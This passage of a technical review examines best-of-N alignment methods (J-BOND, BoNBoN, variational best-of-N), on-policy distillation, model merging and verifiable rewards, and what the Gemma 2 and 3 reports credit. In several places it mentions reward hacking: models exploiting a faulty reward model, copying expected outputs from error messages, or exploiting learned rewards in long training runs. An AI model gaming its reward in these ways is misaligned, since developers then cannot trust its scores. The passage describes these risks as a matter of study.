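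4. For the backward part, y gets a reward of −log 16, or −2.77, if it scores lower than both anchor responses. Otherwise its reward is 0. The system subtracts log(π(y) / π_anchor(y)) and a baseline, then makes a REINFORCE update.
5. An optional extra KL penalty keeps the policy near the anchor.
6. The anchor moves a small part of the way towards the new policy, as it does in WARP.

The odd value of −log 16 makes up for having only two anchor responses. A median response scores lower than both of them one time in four, so its average reward is −2.77 / 4 = −0.69. That equals log 0.5, the reward BOND should give to a median response. At other quantiles the match is approximate:

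| Reward quantile | Intended reward, log q | Average J-BOND reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −2.30 | −2.25 |
| 0.25 | −1.39 | −1.56 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.75 | −0.29 | −0.17 |
| 0.90 | −0.11 | −0.03 |

The reward for any single response is still crude. A median response gets −2.77 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. J-BOND relies on averaging over many prompts, 128 per step in the Gemma experiments, to reduce this noise. Sessa and colleagues also tried a separate reward for responses that scored between the two anchors, but saw no benefit.

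### J-BOND against REINFORCE

The Gemma experiments used the 2B and 7B models, conversation prompts and a large reward model. On the 7B model, Sessa and colleagues compared an anchor that moved 2% of the way toward the current policy at every step with one that jumped to the current policy every 50 steps. Reward rose equally fast in both runs, but the gradual anchor kept the policy much closer to the reference model. On the 2B model, a faster anchor raised the reward sooner, and a stronger extra KL penalty slowed the policy's drift and improved the trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

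They then compared J-BOND on the 7B model with four REINFORCE runs, whose KL penalties ranged from 0.001 to 1. REINFORCE was sensitive to the penalty, and stronger penalties led to lower rewards. J-BOND's reward kept rising while its KL divergence grew almost linearly, and it had a better trade-off between reward and KL than every REINFORCE run. The steady KL growth fits the theory, which predicts that each further round of best-of-2 adds close to log 2, or 0.69.

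Much of J-BOND's lead over REINFORCE may come from its moving anchor and not from imitating best-of-N. Each REINFORCE run used the SFT model as a fixed anchor, and REINFORCE with a moving anchor had nearly matched Gemma 1.1 in the WARP experiments. Separating the two effects would require a REINFORCE baseline with a moving anchor, trained on the same data.

The experiments also measured reward with the same reward model used to train the policies, so reward hacking could have gone undetected. In the introduction, Sessa and colleagues claim better benchmark scores and side-by-side results against models such as Mixtral, but their experiments section has no table of either. It refers instead to the human comparison of Gemma 1.1 with Mistral 7B, which does not isolate the algorithm's effect.

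### BoNBoN and variational best-of-N

Two university groups published similar methods within weeks of BOND. Gui and colleagues at the University of Chicago called theirs BoNBoN. In BoNBoN, the reference model generates n responses to each prompt in advance, and the policy trains on the best and worst of them.

BoNBoN uses the squared loss from IPO, which pulls the shift in log-odds towards the preferred response to a set target. Instead of tuning the target, Gui and colleagues set it to the average shift that best-of-n produces between its best and worst samples:

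(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

This is 1 for n = 2, 5.5 for n = 4 and about 18 for n = 8. As with SLiC-HF's ranking loss, the policy could reduce this loss while making both responses less likely. In tests, probability moved to very long responses. BoNBoN therefore adds supervised training on the best response, which corresponds to the forward KL term in BOND's loss.

The team tested BoNBoN on TL;DR summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data with Pythia-2.8B, an open model. BoNBoN reached a higher win rate than DPO or IPO for the same change in KL divergence or length. DPO and IPO could match its win rate, but at some settings their responses became nearly twice as long. Supervised training on the best responses alone improved the model only slightly, which supports using the losing responses too. But the team used the same reward model to label the training data and to measure win rates,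 so the tests could not show whether BoNBoN exploits a faulty reward model.

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues at ETH Zürich, 2024) minimises only the backward divergence, using PPO, and estimates the quantiles before training begins. N is a parameter in the reward formula, so changing it from 10 to 100 requires no extra samples.

| | J-BOND | BoNBoN | Variational best-of-N |
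|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence or loss | Forward and backward KL | Forward KL plus an IPO-style loss | Backward KL |
| Reference or anchor samples | Two per prompt at each step | n per prompt, in advance | Usually 200 per prompt, in advance |
| Way to reach a larger N | Continue training | Draw more samples | Change N in the formula |

Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, to write positive film reviews, using each method with many settings. Across all methods, 50% of the runs with the best trade-offs between win rate and KL divergence used variational best-of-N, 42% used DPO, and PPO and BoNBoN accounted for 4% each. With average reward in place of win rate, variational best-of-N again accounted for 50%, and PPO was second at 33%.

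They also tested summaries with N = 100, scored by a larger, separate reward model. Variational best-of-N beat PPO when sampling was fairly predictable (temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5) and roughly matched it when sampling was more random. Actual best-of-N sampling beat every trained policy. For one Reddit post, the SFT model's summary scored 3.1, PPO's 4.6, variational best-of-N's 6.8 and the true best of 100 scored 9.2. This is only one example, but the order matches the overall results, and it shows how much of best-of-N's benefit the trained policy can fail to gain.

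Amini and colleagues also measured the noise in their quantile estimates. For 5,000 prompts, they tested whether estimates from smaller samples differed detectably from estimates based on 600 responses. With 20 samples, 4% of prompts showed a difference, and with 250 none did. The 4% figure somewhat understates how often the estimates were off, because a statistical test on 20 samples can detect only large errors. There is more direct evidence that small samples are adequate: at N = 10, policies trained with 32 samples per prompt stayed competitive with those trained with more.

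### Mistakes in the reward model's ranking

BOND uses only the ranking of rewards, so exaggerating the top response's score has no effect. But if the reward model ranks a bad response first, BOND treats that response as the best, however accurately q is estimated.

Suppose that 1% of the reference model's responses are bad but contain some quirk that makes the reward model rank them above all others. Best-of-N returns one of them whenever at least one appears among the N samples, with probability 1 − 0.99^N:

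| N | Chance of returning a bad response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 64 | 47% |
| 256 | 92% |

A policy that matched the target perfectly would give bad responses as often as the target does. Eight rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to N = 256, so J-BOND could in principle reach N = 256 with only two anchor samples at a time. With J-BOND, developers don't have to fix a penalty strength in advance, but they still have to decide when to stop training.

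*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives a worst-case result with the same pattern. Let ε be the reward model's error, and let M be the largest factor by which the ideal policy raises any response's probability. In the hardest cases, a policy chosen with the faulty rewards loses at least Mε/4 of true reward, provided that M ≥ 4 and Mε ≤ 1. Best-of-N can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of N, so imitating such an ideal policy would require N to be at least M.

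A more accurate reward model reduces the problem at its source. Sessa and colleagues describe BOND as complementary to WARM, whose averaged reward model could do the ranking. The averaged model would still reward any quirk that all its component models reward.

### Later tests and alternatives

BOND appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, according to the references in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026). In *Faster WIND* (2024), Yang, Mei and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind, had already proved that if best-of-N training continues indefinitely, the policy converges to a Nash equilibrium much like the one that Munos and colleagues sought. If nothing keeps the policy close to the reference model, it ends up giving only the responses that the reward model ranks highest.

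Yang and colleagues called repeated BOND "prohibitively expensive" and proposed WIND (win rate dominance), which aims for nearly the same equilibrium. WIND compares two of the policy's own responses to each prompt and uses the result in a regression loss. In the version of the paper from February 2025, they compared it with a variant of J-BOND and with SPPO, another self-play method. All three started from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained for three rounds, with 20,000 prompts per round. MT-Bench, on which GPT-4 scores multi-turn conversations out of 10, gave these results:

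| Method | MT-Bench, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | GSM8K, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 8.03 | 7.94 | 7.91 | 74.9% |
| J-BOND variant | 7.86 | 7.85 | 7.78 | 76.1% |
| WIND | 7.99 | 8.06 | 8.20 | 77.2% |

WIND improved with each round, while the J-BOND variant fell slightly on MT-Bench and ended where it began on GSM8K. WIND also generated its training data faster. But the differences are small and have no error bars, and the J-BOND variant was a baseline in a paper promoting another method. The results give some reason to doubt that J-BOND keeps improving a policy for as long as its reward rises, but they are weak evidence about Google's own version.

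In *Compute Aligned Training*, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) question whether training should aim for a single response. Developers increasingly let a model make many attempts at a hard problem, and a policy that concentrates on a few safe answers wastes those attempts. For systems that will still use best-of-N when they answer, Ousherovitch and Tewari propose ordinary reinforcement learning with each response's update multiplied by N × q^(N−1), the weight from the best-of-N distribution. This trains the policy to write responses that are likely to be selected.

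They tested the broader idea on the MATH benchmark by training a Mistral 7B model to find at least one correct answer in 64 attempts. Its success rate with 64 attempts was 67.6%, compared with 59.8% for standard supervised training, but its success rate with one attempt was lower, at 13.5% compared with 15.8%. The standard errors are about two points, so the gain is more certain than the loss.

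## Gemma 2, on-policy distillation and model merging

The *Gemma 2* technical report dates from August 2024, the month after BOND appeared. In it, the Gemma Team credits published papers for two parts of its post-training, on-policy distillation and model merging. The team does not name its reinforcement learning algorithm and says only that it is similar to the one for Gemma 1.1.

### The August 2024 recipe

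Gemma 2 comes in three sizes, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The team's post-training had four parts:

| Part | What the team did | Credit in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trained on prompts with responses written mostly by a larger "teacher" model | None |
| On-policy distillation | Trained the model to match the teacher's probabilities on text the model itself wrote | Two papers, one from outside Google |
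| RLHF | Used an algorithm similar to Gemma 1.1's and a much larger reward model | The first Gemma report |
| Merging | Averaged models from runs with different hyperparameters (training settings) | A paper by Ramé and colleagues |

The team added internal and public sources to the Gemma 1.1 data. It used the prompts but not the answers from LMSYS-chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This fits a recipe in which the teacher writes most of the responses.

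The team describes the teacher only as "a larger model". The 27B model is the largest in the Gemma 2 family, so if it had a teacher in post-training, that teacher came from outside the family and was presumably a Gemini model.

The reward model was an order of magnitude larger than the policy and more oriented towards conversations with several turns. If that ratio held for every size, the reward model would have had about 20 billion parameters for the smallest policy and 270 billion for the largest, but the team gives no figures. A reward model this large slows training less than its size suggests, because it processes a finished response all at once, while the policy writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

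### Why the teacher's text is not enough

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to match the probabilities that a larger model, the teacher, assigns to each next token. Usually, the student trains on responses written in advance by a person or the teacher.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, pointed out a mismatch between this training and actual use. During training, the student always continues text it didn't write, but when it answers a user, it continues its own text, including any mistakes. After a wrong step in a calculation, for example, the half-finished answer may be unlike anything in its training data, which makes the next token more likely to be wrong too.

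The damage grows with length. Suppose a student makes a mistake at 1% of tokens as long as its answer is on track. The table gives the average number of bad tokens in two extreme cases, one where it recovers immediately and one where it never recovers:

| Length of response | Recovers immediately | Never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 tokens | 1 | 37 |
| 1,000 tokens | 10 | 901 |

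A real student is somewhere in between. Training on more of the teacher's text might lower the 1%, but that text contains few examples of recovery because the teacher rarely makes the student's mistakes. Researchers who train robots by imitation had met the same problem. They let the learner act, had an expert label what it should have done in each situation it reached, and trained it on those labels. Agarwal and colleagues applied this method to language models, with the teacher as the expert.

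### A loss that mixes two kinds of text

Their method, generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), minimises

(1 − λ) × (average of D over fixed responses) + λ × (average of D over the student's responses)

D is the divergence between the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token, averaged over the tokens of a response. The number λ is the share of training on the student's own text. With λ = 0, this is ordinary distillation on fixed text, and with λ = 1 it is fully on-policy. One step goes as follows:

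1. With probability λ, the student writes responses to a batch of prompts. Otherwise, the system takes prompts and responses from the fixed dataset.
2. The teacher reads each response and gives its probabilities for every next token.
3. The system changes the student's parameters to reduce D.

The third step treats the student's text as fixed. It corrects the student's predictions at each point in the response, but does not train it to produce text on which the two models agree. Agarwal and colleagues chose this because it makes training stable and computationally efficient. They applied the method after SFT because the student must already be able to write reasonable text when the method starts.

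In both on-policy distillation and RLHF, the model learns from its own responses, but distillation provides much more detailed feedback. For a 200-token response, a reward model gives one score, while a teacher gives 200 sets of probabilities, one for each token position.

In *Gemma 2*, "distillation" also refers to part of pre-training. The team trained the 2B and 9B models to match a teacher's probabilities on existing text, which corresponds to λ = 0. Only the distillation in post-training uses text generated by the student.

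### The choice of divergence

A student that is too small to copy the teacher exactly has to get something wrong, and D determines what. Suppose a response has reached "21 − 15 =", and the two models give these probabilities:

| Next token | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 95% | 30% |
| 5 | 1% | 60% |
| 4 | 4% | 10% |

The forward KL divergence, from teacher to student, is 1.02, nearly all of it because the student gives too little probability to 6. The reverse KL, from student to teacher, is 2.20, mostly because the student gives 60% probability to a token to which the teacher gives almost none. As with BOND, minimising forward KL encourages a model to cover everything the target might produce, while minimising reverse KL encourages it to avoid what the target would not produce.

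Agarwal and colleagues also tried a compromise, the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares the teacher P and the student Q with a blend of the two, M = βP + (1 − β)Q:

JSD(β) = β × KL(P ‖ M) + (1 − β) × KL(Q ‖ M)

Training with this divergence is similar to training with forward KL when β is near 0 and with reverse KL when β is near 1. Unlike either KL, this divergence has an upper limit, which is 0.69 for β = 0.5. In the example, the divergence is 0.28.

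The best divergence depended on the task. For news summaries, versions closer to reverse KL did better when the student sampled at random, but the choice hardly mattered when it always took the most likely token. In translation, the Jensen–Shannon versions did better than both KL divergences. For general instruction following, the task closest to Gemma's, reverse KL did much better than forward KL. The researchers suggest that reverse KL makes a small model focus on the main point of an instruction.

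### Results on T5

The teacher was a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters, and the students had 77 million, 250 million and 800 million. All had already had supervised training on the task. ROUGE-2 and BLEU measure how closely a summary or translation matches a human one.

| Task | Teacher | Students before distillation, smallest first | Gain compared with usual distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
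| News summaries (ROUGE-2) | 22 | 13.4, 17.9, 19.6 | 2.1 times |
| English–German translation (BLEU) | 28 | 25.6, 27.0, not given | 1.7 times |
| Grade-school maths (accuracy) | 27.9% | 4.6%, 10.2%, 20.5% | 1.9 times |

The last column compares improvements, not final scores. Averaged over student sizes, on-policy distillation improved a student's ROUGE-2 score about 2.1 times as much as usual distillation did.

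The experiments that varied λ most directly support training on the student's own text. On maths problems, training only on the student's solutions beat training on fixed solutions or on an even mix of the two, and accuracy generally rose with the student's share above 25%. On summarisation, the method using 5% of the articles and no human-written summaries beat ordinary distillation using all the articles and their summaries.

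The gains on general instruction following were smaller. Agarwal and colleagues distilled a T5 model on 5.36 million examples from 62 tasks, then tested it on benchmarks outside the training data. They reported gains of about 2 points on BIG-Bench Hard and 1 point on MMLU, where the teacher had led the student by about 10 and 17 points. These results are a better guide to what to expect for a chat model than a doubled gain on one narrow task.

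Having the student write text made training on the maths problems 1.8 to 2.2 times as expensive as using fixed responses. The researchers argue that this is worth paying because most of a popular model's cost comes from answering users. In a further experiment, they combined distillation with reinforcement learning by maximising

(1 − α) × reward − α × D

The second term replaces the usual KL penalty, so it pulls the student towards the teacher instead of towards the student's starting point. Trained with a reward for factual consistency, a 250-million-parameter student wrote summaries that were more consistent with the source articles than those of its teacher, which was twelve times as large. The Gemma Team lists distillation under supervised fine-tuning, separately from RLHF, so it probably did not combine the two in this way.

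### MiniLLM, the credit from outside Google

In the same sentence, the Gemma Team also credits *MiniLLM*, by Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) at Tsinghua University and Microsoft Research, who also trained student models on text the models had generated. *MiniLLM* was published in the same month as the paper by Agarwal and colleagues.

MiniLLM minimises the reverse KL over whole responses, which turns distillation into reinforcement learning. The reward for each token is log(p / q), where p is the teacher's probability for that token and q is the student's. Each token is credited with its own reward plus the rewards of all later tokens. MiniLLM can therefore discourage an early choice that leads to a bad ending, while GKD corrects each prediction separately.

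This extra reach caused problems familiar from RLHF, which Gu and colleagues addressed with three changes:

- The rewards were noisy. For the current token, the system therefore computes the average over the whole vocabulary exactly and samples only the later ones.
- Small students learned to repeat phrases, which the teacher scored highly. The text therefore comes from a blend of 20% teacher and 80% student probabilities.
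- Totals over many tokens favoured short and even empty responses. The system therefore divides the later rewards by the number of remaining tokens.

They tested the method on instruction following, with larger models than the T5 experiments had used. GPT-4 scored the responses relative to reference answers (100 means equal). On 500 held-out prompts from Dolly, a collection of human-written instructions and answers, the results were:

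| Training | OPT, 1.3B student | LLaMA, 7B student |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written responses only | 52.6 | 73.0 |
| Teacher's probabilities on fixed text | 52.7 | 73.7 |
| Teacher-written responses | 51.0 | 73.6 |
| MiniLLM | 60.7 | 76.4 |
| Teacher (13B in both cases) | 70.3 | 79.0 |

The usual methods barely improved on training without a teacher. MiniLLM closed 46% of the gap between that baseline and the teacher for the OPT student and 57% for the LLaMA student. For the LLaMA student, human judges also preferred MiniLLM's responses to the other students' responses.

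Agarwal and colleagues argue that GKD is simpler and more stable than MiniLLM because it does not need MiniLLM's three fixes, but they did not test it against MiniLLM. The Gemma Team cites both papers, which identifies the general technique but not the exact loss. It does not state the divergence, the value of λ or whether it used reinforcement learning for this step.

### The credit for merging

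*Gemma 2* cites only one paper by Ramé and colleagues, WARP, which averages policies. It does not cite WARM, their method for averaging reward models. The team reports one large reward model and does not mention averaging several.

It is less clear how much of WARP the Gemma Team used. The team's description fits only the second of WARP's three averages, which combines separately trained policies. The team varied the hyperparameters between runs, as in WARM, whereas WARP's main experiments varied only the order of the prompts. The team does not say how many models it averaged, whether it used spherical interpolation, or whether its KL penalty had a moving anchor.

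The team also writes that it averaged "the models obtained after each phase". This could mean that it merged several SFT models, started RLHF from the result and then merged several RLHF models, or that it averaged an SFT model with an RLHF model. The second would be close to WARP's step of interpolating back towards the initial model. WARP is credited as a method for Gemma 2, but the credit establishes only that the team averaged policies.

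### Was the reinforcement learning algorithm BOND?

The Gemma 2 report does not mention BOND, even in its reference list. The Gemma Team cites only the first Gemma report for its RLHF algorithm, and that report does not name BOND either. Sessa and colleagues identified Gemma 1.1's algorithm as J-BOND, and they were in a position to know because the first three BOND authors are all core contributors to *Gemma*. Gemma 1.1 almost certainly used J-BOND, with a probability of perhaps 98%.

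For Gemma 2, the evidence is indirect. The overlap in people is large:

| Paper | Authors | Core contributors to Gemma 2 | Other roles in Gemma 2 | Not listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOND | 20 | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| WARP | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| On-policy distillation (Agarwal and colleagues) | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| MiniLLM | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Nearly half of Gemma 2's 28 core contributors co-wrote BOND. Sessa is one of the four people who share first place in the list, and Robert Dadashi, BOND's second author, is a technical lead. However, most of WARP's authors also worked on Gemma 2, and their experiments used REINFORCE, so the overlap alone does not show whether the team chose J-BOND, REINFORCE or another algorithm.

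The dates do not fully explain why *Gemma 2* does not cite the BOND paper, which is dated 19 July 2024. The leaderboard in the current version of *Gemma 2* includes a model labelled 25 July, so the team was still editing after BOND was public, though they may have updated the leaderboard without returning to the paragraph on RLHF. *Gemma 2* also cites WARP, which was only a month older than BOND. Sessa and colleagues, in turn, left Gemma 2 out of their list of models trained with J-BOND, although Google had released the first two Gemma 2 models in late June. They introduced that list with "such as", so it may not be complete.

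There are three plausible readings of "similar":

- **J-BOND with adjustments.** The team kept the algorithm and changed settings such as the speed of the anchor. This is the natural meaning when people describe their own earlier method.
- **A successor to J-BOND.** The team still imitated best-of-N sampling but had changed the method enough that the BOND paper no longer described it accurately. This would also help to explain the missing citation.
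- **REINFORCE with a moving anchor.** WARP's authors had used this on Gemma 7B, and it shares J-BOND's anchor and the form of its updates. Someone could call the two similar, but it would be odd to cite Gemma 1.1 for it and not WARP.

One of the first two readings is probably right, with about 85% confidence, but the evidence does little to show which. On the scale used for Google's other documents, BOND counts as an uncredited description in *Gemma 2*, and readers can identify it only by consulting another paper.

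### What the experiments tested

The report's ablations, experiments that change one component at a time, cover pre-training, architecture and formatting. In the main one, distillation from a 7B teacher raised the average score of a 2B model trained on 500 billion tokens from 60.3 to 67.7 on three benchmarks. This supports distillation on fixed text during pre-training but does not test on-policy distillation. Other ablations compare deep with wide networks, two kinds of attention, and several window sizes. The report includes no run without on-policy distillation, without merging, or with a smaller reward model.

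There is better evidence for the post-training recipe as a whole. Human raters held conversations with the models in 500 scenarios, with about eight user turns each, and scored them from 1 to 5. The table sets their scores beside the average of the pre-trained models on eight benchmarks:

| Model | Pre-trained model, benchmark average | Chat model, user satisfaction | Chat model, goal achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
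| First generation, 7B (chat version 1.1) | 62.4 | 3.32 | 3.36 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 50.0 | 3.64 | 3.88 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 70.2 | 4.04 | 4.08 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 74.4 | 4.20 | 4.24 |

The 2B model started from a much weaker pre-trained model than Gemma 1.1 7B did, yet raters preferred talking to it, so post-training probably explains most of the improvement. The new reward model's focus on longer conversations may have helped, but so may the teacher's responses, the extra prompts, on-policy distillation or merging, all of which the team introduced or changed in the same generation.

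## Gemma 3 names its methods and Gemma 4 refers back to it

The Gemma Team published the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* in March 2025, seven months after the Gemma 2 report, and credited BOND for the first time. Its account of post-training methods is the fullest in the series, although it is only two short paragraphs long. The team left both paragraphs out for Gemma 4.

### Who gets the credit

Gemma 3 comes in four sizes, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The Gemma 3 Technical Report describes post-training that uses an "improved version" of knowledge distillation, with a large instruction-tuned model as teacher, and a reinforcement learning phase based on "improved versions" of BOND, WARM and WARP.

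Some of the rewards used to train Gemma 3 came from weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback. Others were verifiable rewards, which came from automatic checks that ran the model's code or compared its answer to a maths problem with the known answer.

The team cites only work from outside Google for the verifiable rewards. For code execution, it cites *RLEF* (2024), by Gehring, Zheng and colleagues at Meta. For maths, it cites *Tülu 3* (2024), by Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, mainly at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

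| Part of the recipe | Credit | Main affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from a larger teacher | Agarwal and colleagues, plus two older papers | Google |
| Reinforcement learning algorithm | Sessa and colleagues (BOND) | Google |
| Averaged reward models | Ramé and colleagues (WARM) | Google |
| Averaged policies | Ramé and colleagues (WARP) | Google |
| Reward for working code | Gehring and colleagues | Meta |
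| Reward for correct maths | Lambert and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1* | Ai2, DeepSeek |

Gemma 3's credits to Google's own methods are reliable, since all seven WARM authors and 17 of the 20 BOND authors worked on the model. The team had described Gemma 2's reinforcement learning algorithm only as similar to Gemma 1.1's. Since it used J-BOND for Gemma 1.1 and an improved BOND for Gemma 3, it probably used some form of BOND for Gemma 2 too. This raises the earlier estimate from 85% to perhaps 90%.

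The evidence for on-policy distillation is a little weaker for Gemma 3 than for Gemma 2. The Gemma 3 report uses only the term "knowledge distillation", which also covers training on fixed text, and no longer cites MiniLLM. Its citation of Agarwal and colleagues is the only sign that the student trained on its own responses.

### What "improved" leaves out

The Gemma Team does not say what it improved. For BOND, it gives neither N nor the number of best-of-2 rounds, so outsiders cannot tell how far the policy moved from its starting point or how much it was exposed to mistakes in the reward model's ranking. It also does not say whether it used J-BOND or another version.

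For WARM, the team does not say how many reward models it used, how large they were, or how it made them differ. For WARP, it does not say how many policies it merged, how many rounds it ran, or whether it kept the moving anchor and the step back towards the starting model.

The order of the steps is also unclear. The team may have finished distillation before starting reinforcement learning, or used the teacher in both. It may have merged policies once at the end, or after each phase as it did for Gemma 2. The team leaves supervised fine-tuning out of the paragraph on techniques, but in the safety section reports using it, along with RLHF, to discourage harmful responses.

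### Rewards from running code

Gehring and colleagues wanted models to make better use of error messages. In their method, reinforcement learning with execution feedback (RLEF), one training example goes as follows:

1. The model writes a program for a competitive programming problem.
2. The system runs the program on a small set of public tests. If any test fails, it adds the results to the conversation and the model tries again, up to three attempts in all.
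3. The system runs the final program on a larger set of private tests as well.
4. The model gets a reward of 1 if every test passes and −1 if any test fails. Any response without valid code costs it 0.2.

The private tests stop the model from earning the reward by copying expected outputs from the error messages. The researchers trained the model using PPO, with a KL penalty for diverging from the starting model.

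The researchers started from Meta's Llama 3.1 chat models and tested them on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems. With up to three attempts, the 70B model's success rate rose from 27.5% to 40.1%, and the 8B model's from 10.5% to 16.0%. When the researchers replaced the real error messages with messages from an unrelated problem, the trained models repaired their programs much less often, so the models had learned to use the feedback rather than just try again.

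The Gemma Team's phrase "code execution feedback" could mean this whole loop or only a reward for passing tests. The difference matters because RLEF's gains can depend on the error messages. When the 8B model wrote three independent programs instead of revising its work, RLEF training lowered its success rate on CodeContests from 11.8% to 9.7%.

### Rewards from known answers

Lambert and colleagues named a simpler scheme reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They kept the usual RLHF objective, with its KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a check that gives 10 points for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. They used about 30,000 prompts. Half were maths problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets, and half were instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit.

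RLVR was the last step of their recipe, after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They published scores from before and after it:

| Model | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | MATH, before | MATH, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 84.3 | 87.6 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 93.5 | 93.5 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 94.2 | 95.5 | 59.9 | 67.3 |

The gains were mostly small, even though the training problems came from the same collections as the test problems.

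DeepSeek got a much larger effect from a similar reward. It trained R1-Zero from a pre-trained model without supervised fine-tuning. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses, and each earned points for a correct answer and for keeping its reasoning separate from the answer. DeepSeek calculated each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and all follow the format, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

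According to the paper's revised version, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses also grew much longer because the model learned to check its work and try other approaches. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning problems after finding that they led to reward hacking in large training runs.

Some of Google's work with verifiable rewards probably began independently of these papers. DeepSeek published R1 only two months before the Gemma 3 report, so the Gemma Team may already have been using maths rewards and then cited the best-known accounts of them. In 2023, Google DeepMind's ReST-EM used automatic checks to filter solutions to maths and coding problems, but the team does not cite it.

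### Putting the rewards together

A team that uses several rewards has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose the reward model gives 1 point to a correct answer to a maths problem and 3 points to a wrong but better-written one. If correctness adds 1 point, the wrong answer scores higher, 3 to 2, but if it adds 10, the correct answer scores higher, 11 to 3. The weight matters even with BOND, which uses only the ranking of the answers, because it changes which one ranks first.

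The outside papers give reasons for caution about adding the two kinds of reward together. Lambert and colleagues tried this on GSM8K and got noisier results than with the correctness check alone. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek used learned reward models for general prompts, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second reinforcement learning stage, because longer training on them risked reward hacking. The Gemma Team gives no weights or schedule, and does not say whether it added the rewards together or used different ones for different prompts.

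Right-or-wrong rewards also fit awkwardly with J-BOND as Sessa and colleagues published it. Their penalty of −2.77 applies only to a response that scores lower than both of the anchor's, so a wrong answer gets it only when both anchor answers are right. If the anchor solves a problem one time in ten, that happens 1% of the time. The table compares the average gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers with the gap needed to imitate best-of-2 exactly:

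| Anchor's success rate | Gap needed for best-of-2 | Gap under J-BOND's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 2.40 | 2.25 |

J-BOND's rule barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones on hard problems, where the model has most to learn. The policy would have to learn mainly from J-BOND's other part, which trains it on the better of the anchor's two answers. The Gemma Team's improvements may have included a fix for this, but nothing in the report confirms it.

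### The gain over Gemma 2

The Gemma Team reports that Gemma 3 27B had a preliminary score of 1338 on Chatbot Arena on 8 March 2025, compared with 1220 for Gemma 2 27B. Chatbot Arena is a public site where people compare answers without knowing which models wrote them. On its Elo scale, a 118-point lead means Gemma 3 should win about 66% of comparisons with Gemma 2.

The benchmark scores of the pre-trained and chat models suggest where most of the improvement came from:

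| Test | Gemma 2 27B, pre-trained | Gemma 2 27B, chat | Gemma 3 27B, pre-trained | Gemma 3 27B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 42.1 | 55.6 | 50.0 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | 74.6 | 91.1 | 82.6 | 95.9 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 51.2 | 51.8 | 48.8 | 87.8 |
| MBPP (coding) | 60.8 | 67.4 | 65.6 | 74.4 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 75.2 | 76.2 | 78.6 | 76.9 |

The pre-trained model improved by 8 points on MATH, while the chat model improved by 33. On HumanEval, the pre-trained model got slightly worse, but the chat model improved by 36 points. Post-training therefore probably explains most of the gain on both tests, although the scores before and after it are only roughly comparable because the prompts may differ. The maths gain is unlikely to come mainly from test problems leaking into the training data, because the score also rose by about 45 points on HiddenMath, a test that Google keeps private.

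The largest gains are in maths and coding, as one would expect from verifiable rewards, though a strong teacher could have produced the same pattern. The Gemma Team doesn't name the teacher model, but Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 91.8 on MATH in the same report, so Google had a model that Gemma could have learned from to reach its score of 89.

The report has no experiment that would distinguish between these explanations. Its ablations cover attention, long inputs, image handling and teacher size, and the team compared teacher sizes by how well the student predicted text. None of the ablations removes BOND, WARM, WARP, distillation or a verifiable reward from post-training.

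Even with such experiments, each method might not have a single share of the gain. Suppose distillation and maths rewards have these effects on a model's maths score (the numbers are invented):

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50 |
| Distillation only | 80 |
| Maths rewards only | 78 |
| Both | 89 |

Distillation adds 30 points if it comes first but only 11 if the maths rewards are already in place, because the two methods improve some of the same skills.

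The outside papers can't supply the missing information either. Verifiable rewards added 1 to 7 points on MATH for Tülu 3 but 62 points on AIME for R1-Zero, so their effect depends heavily on the starting model and the amount of training. WARM and WARP might have made long training on human preferences safer without adding much to maths scores.

### Gemma 3n

Google announced Gemma 3n, a version for phones and laptops, in May 2025. In *Announcing Gemma 3n preview* (2025), Gonzalez and Shivanna promised more detail on its architecture in an "upcoming technical report". That report does not seem to have appeared. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, published more than a year later, cites a web page for Gemma 3n.

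Google's *Gemma 3n model card* describes the training data, hardware and test results but not the post-training method. The version published with the downloadable model, Google's *gemma-3n-E4B-it*, refers readers to a blog post and the documentation for the architecture, but doesn't describe the post-training method either.

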